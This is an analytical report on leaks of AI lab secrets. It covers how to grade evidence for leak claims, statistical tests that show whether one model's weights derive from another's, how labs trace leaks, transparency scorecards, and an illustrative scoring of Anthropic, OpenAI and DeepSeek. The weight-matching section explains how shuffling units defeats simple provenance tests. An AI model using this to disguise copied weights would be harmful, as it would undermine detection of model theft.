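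When a search finds something, the searcher has to trace it to its origin. Several outlets, including Fortune (2024), covered the break-in at OpenAI in July 2024, but all were repeating the New York Times, so they count as one account. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) mentioned stolen details about the design of OpenAI's technologies, while ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* added that the hacker was not thought to have obtained training data, algorithms or results. Someone who read only one of these articles could easily have overestimated or underestimated what OpenAI lost.

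### Six grades of evidence

Leak claims vary enormously in quality, so the searcher grades each one. From weakest to strongest, the grades are:

1. **Anonymous rumour.** Nobody with a reputation to lose stands behind the claim.
2. **Named reporting.** A journalist or expert publishes it under their own name, though their sources may be anonymous.
3. **Several independent accounts.** People who did not get the information from each other describe the same thing.
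4. **Technical match.** Researchers compare files or weights and find a similarity that chance can't explain.
5. **Court finding.** A judge or jury has weighed the evidence from both sides.
6. **The lab's own admission.** The lab knows what it had and seldom has a reason to invent a leak.

A leak counts as confirmed if it reaches any of the last three grades. The order of the grades is approximate, because a lab may admit to a leak but play down its contents, and a court rules only on what the parties dispute. For example, the jury that convicted Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets did not have to decide whether Google's language models were secure.

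Grading each claim separately is also better than giving a whole article one grade. A reporter may have solid evidence that a break-in happened but only a guess about what the hacker read.

### How researchers match two sets of weights

A model's weights start out random, and each layer arranges them in thousands of small units whose order is arbitrary. Swapping units 5 and 17, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason to expect two models that started from different random numbers to have similar units in the same positions. But if a developer starts from another model's finished weights, further training usually changes each unit only a little, so unit 17 in the new model is still most similar to unit 17 in the old one.

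Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a statistical test on this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. For each layer, the test pairs the units of one model with the most similar units of the other, then measures how closely the pairs agree in position. If the models are unrelated, every possible pairing is equally likely. With ten units, the chance that all ten line up by luck is 1 in 10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of units and the test combines results from many layers, so the evidence can be overwhelming even if some units don't line up.

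The team ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and it correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in the original training, and still matched. The test did not link two models that the team trained on the same data from different random starts, so similar training without shared weights doesn't produce a match.

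Someone who copies a model can defeat the simple version of this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues designed another version to handle this. In many current models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a copier has to shuffle both sets in the same way to keep the model working. The new version pairs up the units of the two models twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. It no longer gives exact probabilities, but it still worked after the team retrained individual layers from scratch.

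Later methods are faster or harder to evade. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) developed a score that stayed the same when they disguised a model without changing its answers. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full weights take up about 15 gigabytes. It found the right parent for all 13 models in their main test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons. They caution that this shows only that the tool made no errors at that scale. A true error rate of nearly 3% could still produce no errors in 107 independent trials.

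Researchers who test whether one model was derived from another worry more about false accusations than missed matches, partly because of a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes the method, which measures how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and compares the resulting curves. The correlation between the two models was 0.927, while unrelated models usually scored between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun the numbers.

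A correlation of 0.927 is suggestive, but each curve has only a few dozen points, and the group that made the accusation also supplied the range for unrelated models. Even if Huawei started from Qwen's weights, that would not be a leak, because Alibaba had published them.

All these tests need both sets of weights, so outsiders can't run them on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 unless someone steals or releases those models' weights. The tests also can't detect stolen methods. If a lab uses a rival's secret methods or distils the rival's model, but starts training from its own random weights, the result will look independent.

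### A confirmed case and an unconfirmed one

The Miqu leak went from the lowest grade of evidence to the highest in about three days. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user posted the model's files on or about 28 January 2024 and noted that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. People guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantised". At that point the leak was a rumour with two weak clues, since anyone can copy a prompt format or choose a suggestive name. Some users thought Mistral had leaked the model deliberately.

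Then Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X. A searcher could also have found his request for credit on the Hugging Face page that hosted the files. *Arthur Mensch*, Hugging Face's log of his account's activity, shows that he opened the request.

A year later, Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu with Meta's Llama 2 and got a probability below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic handles reliably. For Llama 3.1, which Meta trained separately, it was 0.571. The match with Llama 2 supports Mensch's statement that Mistral had built the model from it, but doesn't alone show that the files came from Mistral, because any company could have retrained Llama 2.

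The account of GPT-4's architecture never got beyond the third grade, and may not deserve that grade. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said GPT-4 was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Soumith Chintala of Meta supported the claim the same day, and Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI for Microsoft's Bing, had hinted at it the day before. Chintala did not work at OpenAI and may have heard it from the same source as Hotz. Parakhin's hint is probably better evidence, because Bing was using GPT-4.

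In July SemiAnalysis described 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each, as summarised in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). That makes 1.78 trillion parameters in total, almost the same as the 1.76 trillion in the other account, which has 8 experts with 220 billion each. But the numbers of experts differ, so at least one account gets the design wrong. Both may have started from the same inside figure, in which case they aren't independent.

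Some of the article was also reasoning anyone could have done. SemiAnalysis calculated that eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not serve a trillion-parameter model at about 33 tokens per second if the model used every parameter for every token. OpenAI was serving a larger model at reading speed, on older chips and at a low price, so SemiAnalysis concluded that GPT-4 was sparse. That conclusion is a reconstruction, even if other parts of the article came from a leak.

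Jensen Huang's later remark adds little evidence, because he may have been repeating the same number. A searcher could reasonably give the total size the third grade, noting that the accounts may share a source, and give the number of experts only the second grade.

### How labs trace leaks themselves

A lab that investigates a leak can use records that outsiders never see. The measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe include temporary access rights, which expire after a set period and leave a record of everything the person did with them. Labs can also monitor their networks for unusual transfers from where they store sensitive methods. If a confidential document turns up outside the lab, investigators can list everyone who opened it and check who copied or sent it around that time.

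They also suggest watermarking documents. One way is to give each reader a slightly different copy, for example by varying a word or the spacing at certain points. With two options at each of ten points, a lab can make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distinct copies, enough to identify one reader among a thousand. Mistral's leaked model also carried a watermark, which may have helped the company trace it to a customer, though Mensch didn't say so.

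These methods work much better for files than for ideas. A log shows who opened a training recipe but not who described it in conversation, and if 300 people opened the document for ordinary work, the log hardly narrows the search. Retelling the recipe in different words also removes any identifying mark in the wording.

Labs seldom publish what leak investigations find. Outsiders usually hear of one only when it leads to a lawsuit, a prosecution or a firing that becomes public.

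### What an empty search leaves open

The most serious thefts are probably the hardest to find in public sources. A state that has stolen a training recipe has good reason to keep quiet, because the lab would cut off its access if it learned of the theft, and a rival company would risk a lawsuit by revealing one.

RAND's second-strongest class of attacker can put about 100 specialists and up to $10 million into a year-long operation. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations annually. That is their capacity across all targets, and isn't evidence that any of them has stolen from an AI lab. But a lab might never detect such an attack, let alone announce it.

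Labs also keep quiet about some thefts they detect. OpenAI didn't report the forum break-in to the FBI, so anyone searching official records would probably have missed it.

A short calculation gives an idea of how much an empty search can rule out. Suppose leaks happen at a lab at an average rate of r per year, and each has a probability p of becoming public. Over T years, the expected number of public leaks is rpT. If leaks happen independently, the chance of seeing none is

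e^(−rpT)

This falls to 5% when rpT is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

r ≈ 3 ÷ (pT)

With p = 0.2 and T = 3 years, the bound is five leaks a year. If the lab had more than five leaks a year, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding no leaks in the public record over three years. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below five, because that chance also depends on how likely leaks seemed before the search.

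Nobody knows p, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of leaks that become public (p) | Upper bound after three years with none |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 a year |
| 50% | 2 a year |
| 20% | 5 a year |
| 5% | 20 a year |
| 1% | 100 a year |

Finding no public leaks is weak evidence that a lab rarely leaks, even if p is fairly high. If a fifth of leaks become public, a lab that leaks once a year still has a 55% chance of having no public leak in three years. If the search finds one public leak, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, which raises the upper bound from five leaks a year to about eight.

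The formula also assumes that leaks happen at a steady rate, become public within the period and turn up in the search, and each assumption can fail. A single spy may pass on secrets for years, so leaks aren't fully independent. If every leak took 18 months to become public, the search could find only leaks from the first half of a three-year period, and the bound would double to ten. If the searcher found only 80% of the leaks that were public, the effective p would fall from 0.2 to 0.16 and the bound would rise to about six.

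Using one p for every kind of leak is especially misleading. Perhaps half of accidental code releases become public, but only 1% of thefts by states do. Three years with no known leaks would then limit accidents to two a year and thefts to 100 a year, and the second limit is too high to be useful. Calculating a separate limit for each kind of leak makes more sense, with none given where p could be close to zero.

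### How quickly rivals catch up

Because direct evidence is so limited, one might look for leaks in how quickly rivals match a new method. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. That gap would be suspicious if rivals normally needed two years to work out such a method.

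They don't seem to need that long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model's release date with that of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a combined index.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

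Raschka doesn't name the model that R1 matched, but OpenAI released the o1 preview exactly 130 days before R1. R1 took longer to catch up than three of the other four models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model and was 93 days behind, at the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. A short gap may therefore partly reflect the choice of test.

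These comparisons are an imperfect baseline because they measure overall scores, and a rival can match a score with a different method. The other models may have relied on leaked know-how too. Release dates also don't show when either lab learned a method. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 in November 2024, only about ten weeks after o1's preview.

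DeepSeek could well have developed R1 without a leak. OpenAI had announced that it used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, and that the model did better with more training and more time to think. That gave DeepSeek a clear target, and it already had the reinforcement learning algorithm it would use for R1, which it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. It still had to find a training recipe that worked. Distillation could also have helped, although DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning.

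Suppose someone thought before R1's release that there was a 5% chance that o1's methods had leaked to DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek had a 90% chance of catching up within 130 days with a leak and a 60% chance without one. R1's arrival should then raise her estimate of the chance of a leak only to about 7%. These figures are invented, but as long as rivals often catch up quickly without a leak, a quick response can't raise the estimated chance of a leak much.

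A long gap would not rule out leaks from a lab either. A rival might have the recipe but lack the chips to use it, or might use it only in models it hasn't released.

Arbitrary details would be stronger evidence of a leak than speed. Two labs may independently discover that limiting large attention scores helps, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2. But if a rival's private code used the same unusual threshold, odd variable names and harmless bug, independent discovery would be very hard to believe. Outsiders would normally see that code only if it also leaked or came out in court.

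## How existing scorecards treat publication and leaks

People who score AI companies disagree about whether a lab's disclosures and leaks should count for or against it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives companies points for publishing how they built their models. AI Lab Watch, a website that Zach Stein-Perlman ran to track what AI companies do about safety, asks them to keep some of that research private. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, barely addresses the question.

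### What the scorecards reward

AI Lab Watch sorted its criteria into seven categories. Under "Risk info sharing", it asked companies to share information on incidents, risks and capabilities, but "not share some capabilities research". A copy of the front page from July 2025 survives, but it has only this summary, and no copy of the detailed criterion has turned up. It isn't clear which research Stein-Perlman meant, or how he would have treated a leak or a particular model's technical report.

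In an older essay, *What AI companies should do*, Stein-Perlman (2024) advised against publishing work that makes models more capable, "especially stuff on training", unless it improves safety. He made an exception for the kind of information that Paul Christiano had wanted labs to share, such as test results. Both points appear in a footnote listing less important or more speculative actions. He put more emphasis on safety research, much of which he wanted companies to publish even though some of it also makes models more capable.

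The Transparency Index gives companies credit for disclosing much of what Stein-Perlman would have them withhold. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into a model (20 of them data alone), 30 the model and its release, and 36 how people use it. A rival would learn a lot from some of the disclosures, such as the training code or how the developer carries out each step of its data processing, but nothing useful from others, such as the data centre's water use or the pay of the people who wrote training examples.

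A company could leave all 34 of those indicators unanswered, along with the four on the model's basic properties, architecture, parent models and running costs, and still score 62, well above the 2025 average of 40. A high total therefore doesn't prove that a company publishes its methods.

The Future of Life Institute's index has ten indicators for information sharing, and none covers architecture, training data or training methods. Two are headed "Technical Specifications", but they cover the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot and its published description of how the model should behave. Five are about voluntary cooperation, which includes signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and answering the institute's own survey. The other three cover incident reports, how openly a company's leaders discuss extreme risks, and the company's stance on AI safety laws.

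One of the five cooperation indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. How much a lab publishes about its training does not affect its score on this indicator.

### How the scorers gather evidence and give points

AI Lab Watch relied on public information as interpreted by one person, Stein-Perlman, who also sent companies questions. In *questions for labs*, he thanked Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic for corrections that led him to update the site, and noted that no other lab had yet sent substantive corrections. He wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and that the weights and the scores on particular criteria were "largely judgment calls".

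Stein-Perlman had launched the site in 2024 with different criteria, and readers found many faults in them. One critic objected that the scorecard seemed to penalise companies for releasing weights, when it wasn't clear that doing so was harmful. Someone who had given feedback on the project before its launch agreed that this was a flaw, and thought that releasing the weights of a model like Llama 3 would be good if it was part of a sound overall policy and didn't leak architecture secrets. Stein-Perlman accepted the criticism but didn't think fixing this part of the scorecard would change any lab's score.

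The same critic thought the security scores seemed the wrong way round, because start-ups such as Anthropic and OpenAI had scored better than large technology companies that have spent years protecting valuable systems. He also complained that companies could earn points with voluntary promises, which are easy to break. Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful but said he disagreed with some of the facts, without saying which. The complaint about security is hard to settle because outsiders can't inspect either kind of company's defences.

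In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new one, redoing the content from scratch, so these criticisms may not apply to it. In the announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed real information and that he knew of no better design. Another reader asked what a score of 37% would mean, which the front page doesn't explain.

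The Transparency Index is more systematic. It gives each indicator a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. The team asks every company for a report on its practices. If a company doesn't send one, the team compiles the information itself with the help of an AI agent, and checks the agent's findings by hand. It then discusses the results with the companies. The 2025 edition took a year to produce.

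One indicator covers the methods a developer uses to get its data, such as crawling the web, buying licences or generating text with other models. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI described some methods, but the exact ones were "unclearly stated". CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* found that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had stated its methods clearly.

A developer gets either one point for an indicator or none, which makes the scoring easier to repeat but hides partial disclosure. To earn the point for basic model properties, a developer has to disclose the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture. A developer that discloses everything except the size gets zero, the same as if it had disclosed nothing.

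The Future of Life Institute uses a panel instead. Seven experts read evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the nine companies, and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute then averaged the grades. It didn't fix weights within an area, so one expert could base a grade for information sharing mostly on incident reports and another mostly on chatbot instructions. Because the individual grades are confidential, readers can't tell whether this happened.

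Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source work. The company has a point, because one indicator measures whether a developer stops people from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is hardly possible once anyone can download the weights. But Mistral also got an F for its safety framework, and a company that releases weights can still publish one.

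### What the companies scored

The table shows the two sets of results that bear most directly on sharing information.

| Company | AI Lab Watch: risk info sharing, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch: overall, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute: information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 27% | B+ |
| OpenAI | 32% | 17% | B− |
| xAI | 28% | 3% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 21% | B− |
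| Meta | 0% | 5% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 0% | 3% | not graded |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 1% | D− |

Risk info sharing made up only 8% of the AI Lab Watch total, so it added about 2.8 points to Anthropic's overall score of 27. xAI scored 28 in the category, which added about 2.2 points (0.08 × 28), or about three-quarters of its overall score.

The percentages combine two opposing duties, sharing information about risks and withholding some research. A lab could score 35% by doing about a third of each, or by doing well on one and badly on the other. The zeros are even less informative. DeepSeek may have scored zero for sharing little about risks, for publishing its training methods, or for both.

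The scores are also old. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated the site on 15 September 2025, long before the release of GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude Fable.

The Transparency Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this exaggerates how much companies changed. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to meet, so a company could lose points even if it published the same information. The team also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek got 32 points, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall. Five companies from the 2024 edition had also dropped out.

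Stanford CRFM reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Participation affects scores because a company can use its report to disclose information it has never published. In 2024, companies did this for an average of 16.6 indicators each. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. Anthropic also stopped writing its own report, but its score fell by only five points.

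Some of the decline was real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it had used to train its model, about 6 × 10²³ operations, and in 2025 it no longer did. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower the second time. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, improved. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score any company has received, so it must have satisfied at least 29 of the 34 indicators on how it built its model.

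In the 2025 edition, published that December, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for the four indicators that include size and architecture. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but OpenAI still withholds the size and architecture of GPT-6 Astra.

Releasing weights does not guarantee a company a high score. The five developers in the index with open-weight flagships outscored the eight closed ones on average, but three of the five, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also found that open releases leave out information. It compared sixteen notable ones with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and none included the data recipe that the definition requires.

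### How they treat leaks

None of the three scorecards has a category for whether a lab's methods have leaked. The Transparency Index comes closest, with one indicator for whether a developer discloses how it protects its weights from theft and another for whether it discloses major security incidents involving the model. Both measure disclosure rather than the quality of the security, so a lab that honestly described weak defences could earn a point that a lab with excellent but secret defences would not.

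AI Lab Watch tried to judge security itself, in a category worth 12% of the total score. It asked whether companies were preparing to protect their weights and code from the most capable attackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic 3%, and the other companies zero.

The category covered weights and code, but not necessarily secrets such as a training recipe. In his 2024 essay, Stein-Perlman wrote that weights would be more important to protect than such secrets and seemed easier to secure. He also worried that if a lab guarded its secrets as strictly as its weights, its staff would struggle to talk with outsiders and their thinking might suffer. By his standard, then, a lab should avoid publishing its training methods but needn't guard them as closely as its weights.

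The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it. It does grade them on whether they report serious incidents to governments and to each other. A lab that reported a theft to the government might get some credit, but the indicator is about AI-related incidents in general and may not cover stolen research.

Both indexes also give labs credit for protecting whistleblowers, employees who reveal danger or wrongdoing at their company. If an employee gives a journalist internal test results showing that a model is dangerous, that is a leak by the definition used here, but it reveals nothing about how to build a better model. A scorecard that deducted points for every leak would give labs a reason to silence the employees whom these indexes reward labs for protecting.

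### Why RAND's security levels are not scores

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal directly with stolen methods. They define five insight security levels, one for each of their five classes of attacker, and describe the defences that a lab would need at each:

- Levels 1 and 2 consist of basic security and good industry practice, which many frontier labs may already have in place.
- Level 3 adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme to detect insider threats, and separate networks for sensitive work.
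- Levels 4 and 5 could require isolated rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this might be impossible without a government's help.

At each step, fewer people know the whole of any method. This slows research more than restricting access to weights does, because it limits everyday conversation.

RAND calls its framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so its five levels shouldn't be used as grades. The framework sets out what a lab would need to protect a particular idea from a particular attacker, but not which ideas are worth protecting. A lab that plans to publish a method next month has little reason to protect it at level 4, and shouldn't be marked down for not doing so.

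Outsiders also cannot infer a lab's security level from its record of leaks. A lab with poor defences may have a clean record because no capable attacker has tried to steal from it. A lab at level 3 could meet every requirement and still have a recipe stolen by a state, since only the higher levels are meant to stop such attackers.

A lab can also protect some things better than others. RAND gives the example of a lab that keeps its methods at level 2 and its weights at level 4 of a separate scale. The two accidents at Anthropic in March 2026 were failures of basic practice, but they exposed a draft announcement and the code of a product that customers already had, so they are weak evidence about how carefully the company guards its training recipes.

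The levels would be more useful to an auditor with access to a lab's systems, who could check each measure and report the highest level at which the lab met every requirement. The result would still describe only the lab's defences at the time of the audit and wouldn't show what had already leaked.

### DeepSeek under both standards

The two standards would rate DeepSeek very differently. Its V3 report covers the model's design and much of the training recipe. Anyone who wants labs to disclose how they build models would rank DeepSeek near the top of the major developers. Under Stein-Perlman's rule, the report would count against DeepSeek, because most of what it describes improves training and does little for safety.

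Anthropic withholds its models' size, architecture and training methods, but publishes hundreds of pages on their risks and behaviour. It ranked first in both AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's index.

The next table shows how each scorecard would probably treat five things a lab might do. The entries are inferences from the published criteria, and those for AI Lab Watch are the least certain because the full wording of its criteria is missing.

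| What the lab does | AI Lab Watch | *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes its architecture | no credit, perhaps a penalty | up to 2 points | no effect |
| Publishes its training stages, objectives and code | probably a penalty | up to 3 points | no effect |
| Publishes tests of dangerous capabilities | credit | credit | credit, under risk assessment |
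| Discloses a major security incident | credit | 1 point | possibly credit |
| Loses a training recipe to a thief and tells nobody | no effect unless it comes out | no effect unless it comes out | no effect unless it comes out |

DeepSeek's total of 32 on the Transparency Index is much lower than a reader of its technical report would expect. Anthropic scored higher, even though it publishes far less about how it builds its models. The totals also cover areas such as usage statistics, whistleblower policies and acceptable use rules, where explaining its attention method earns DeepSeek no credit. Counting only the 34 indicators on resources and the four on the model's design gives a better comparison of how much two labs reveal about building their models.

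## Scoring one lab's record, step by step

To score only how a lab handles its know-how, a scorer can ignore most of what the existing indexes measure and look at three things: what the lab has promised about publishing (policy), what it has published about its recent models (practice), and what has got out without its permission (leaks). The method below, which is only an illustration, does this for Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Its scales and weights are judgement calls that nobody has validated.

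She should report the three results separately. If she added them up, a lab that published nothing and leaked often could get the same total as one that published everything and never leaked. She would also have to decide how many published recipes equal one stolen recipe, even though one standard gives points for publishing a recipe and the other takes them away.

### Policy

The scorer asks four questions about what the lab has committed itself to.

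| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a written rule? | yes | partly | no |
| Is it specific? | partly | no | no |
| Is someone responsible for it? | nobody named | nobody named | nobody named |
| Has the lab kept to it? | apparently | untestable | no rule to keep |

Anthropic's 2023 statement is a rule, but the word "generally" makes it only partly specific. The company's recent system cards are consistent with it, though a proper check would require reading everything its researchers have published since 2023.

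OpenAI predicted in its Charter that it would publish less. The prediction came true, but hardly any outcome could have proved it wrong, so the last answer is "untestable" rather than "yes". Scoring such predictions as "yes" would give the vaguest promises the best marks.

DeepSeek gets the weakest answers in this part of the method, even though it has acted much as its founder said it would in his 2024 interview. That result is reasonable, because the interview doesn't bind the company and DeepSeek hasn't promised to keep publishing.

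### Practice

For each of the lab's last three flagship models, the scorer codes architecture, training data and training lessons as withheld (0), partial (1) or full (2). The practice figure is

P = (sum of the nine codes) ÷ 18

She should settle some rules before she starts, or she may decide doubtful cases in favour of whichever lab she prefers. Here, an update such as Fable 5.1 counts as a separate model, and releasing the weights counts as full disclosure of the architecture. The number of chips doesn't count, because computing power isn't one of the three items. Reports of misbehaviour during training count as risk information unless they would help a rival build a stronger model. Without this last rule, the withholding standard would penalise a lab for warning people about its own model.

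| Lab | Model | Architecture | Data | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0* | 0* | 0* |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0* | 1* | 0* |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 2 | 1* | 1 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 1* | 0* | 0* |

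An asterisk marks a provisional code, which a fuller search could change.

The zeros are easy to assign, but the codes for data are harder. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic names its web crawler, ClaudeBot, and says it doesn't crawl pages that require a login. The company also mentions removing duplicates and classifying text, and gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cut-off. This barely qualifies for a 1, because a competitor would have assumed most of it, though not the exact date, and a website owner can use the crawler's name to block it. The other two models get the same code because Anthropic's summary has hardly changed between versions.

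**OpenAI.** Astra's data gets a 1 because of the European filing. OpenAI states there that its answers about types and amounts of data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so GPT-6.2 Astra gets a 1 too, assuming it belongs to the same lifecycle. OpenAI adds that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. Rivals can infer that the company trained a new base model, but not how. No comparable account of GPT-5.6 Sol's data has turned up.

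DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro's design in full. Each of its 61 layers has 384 expert sub-networks, six of which process any given token, plus one that processes every token. Most layers alternate between two ways of compressing what the model stores about earlier text. One keeps an entry for every four tokens and uses only the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other keeps an entry for every 128 tokens and uses them all. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and a tenth as much memory for stored text.

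DeepSeek is much vaguer about data. It trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other material, and filtered out mass-produced and templated pages. It gives no proportions and names no websites, so the code for data is 1.

The training lessons are unusually detailed. DeepSeek gives the learning rate and batch size, and describes two fixes for sudden jumps in the prediction error. It traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One fix has the router choose experts using the model's weights from some steps earlier. This slows training by about 20%, so the software switches it on only after a jump and later switches it off. The other fix keeps certain values inside the network from going beyond 10. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either fix works.

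A rival with unstable training could try both fixes within days. It would still lack the tasks and worked examples that DeepSeek used in post-training, so this code is also 1. V4-Pro's training lessons get the same code as Fable's training data, although DeepSeek wrote many pages and Anthropic wrote a paragraph. The method's biggest weakness is that "partial" covers everything from a crawler's name to most of a recipe.

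V3.2 has the same total and active parameter counts as V3, and DeepSeek released its weights. V3.2 keeps V3's code for data. On training lessons, the V4 report adds that V4's post-training largely followed V3.2's, with a different final stage.

V4.1-Flash is a more debatable choice. DeepSeek calls it the smallest model in a new family but says it beats V4-Pro on benchmarks, which makes it the flagship by the definition used here. The release announcement gives 552 billion parameters, with 8 billion active when processing input and 16 billion when generating output. Its only details on training are "new pre-training methods" and more reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek documented this model as fully as V4-Pro, the row's score would rise from 1 to 4.

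| Lab | Architecture and lessons (of 12) | Data (of 6) | Total (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 3 | 3 (17%) |
| OpenAI | 0 | 2 | 2 (11%) |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 2 | 9 (50%) |

By the disclosure standard, DeepSeek is well ahead. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is not meaningful, because changing a single provisional code could erase it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found a clearer difference between the two a year earlier. Anthropic earned the point on every indicator where OpenAI did, except those for a bug bounty and a policy on keeping and deleting users' data. But most of the index's indicators have little to do with how a lab builds its models.

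Anthropic and OpenAI have perfect records in the first column by the withholding standard, and DeepSeek's 7 is bad. Someone who holds this view might still want labs to name their data sources, which matter more to authors than to rivals. She would then count disclosure in the data column as good, but DeepSeek scores no better than OpenAI there.

### Leaks

For each documented case, the scorer multiplies three numbers:

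score = severity × confidence × 0.5^(t ÷ 2)

Severity is 0 if the leaked material wouldn't help anyone build a model, 1 if it would help a little, 2 if it covers an important part of the design or recipe, and 3 if a rival could use it to skip much of the research. Confidence is how sure the scorer is that a leak of that severity happened. It runs from about 0.1 for an anonymous rumour to 1 for the lab's own admission, and a confirmed break-in with unknown contents gets well below 1. The last factor halves the score every two years, where t is the number of years since the information left the lab. A leak of severity 3 from two years ago, with a confidence of 0.9, scores 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35.

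These are the scores for early December 2026:

| Lab | Case | Severity | Confidence | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | draft announcement, March 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Code, March 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Anthropic | Claude Code, February 2025 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI | forum break-in, early 2023 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 article, July 2023 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
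| DeepSeek | exposed database, January 2025 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0 |

The totals are 1.22 for Anthropic, 0.52 for OpenAI and 0 for DeepSeek. In the DeepSeek case, the security firm Wiz found a database open to anyone on the internet. Wiz reported finding chat histories, secret keys and operational details in it, but no model designs or training methods. The table leaves out the parameter counts in Microsoft's papers and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers because neither is an established leak.

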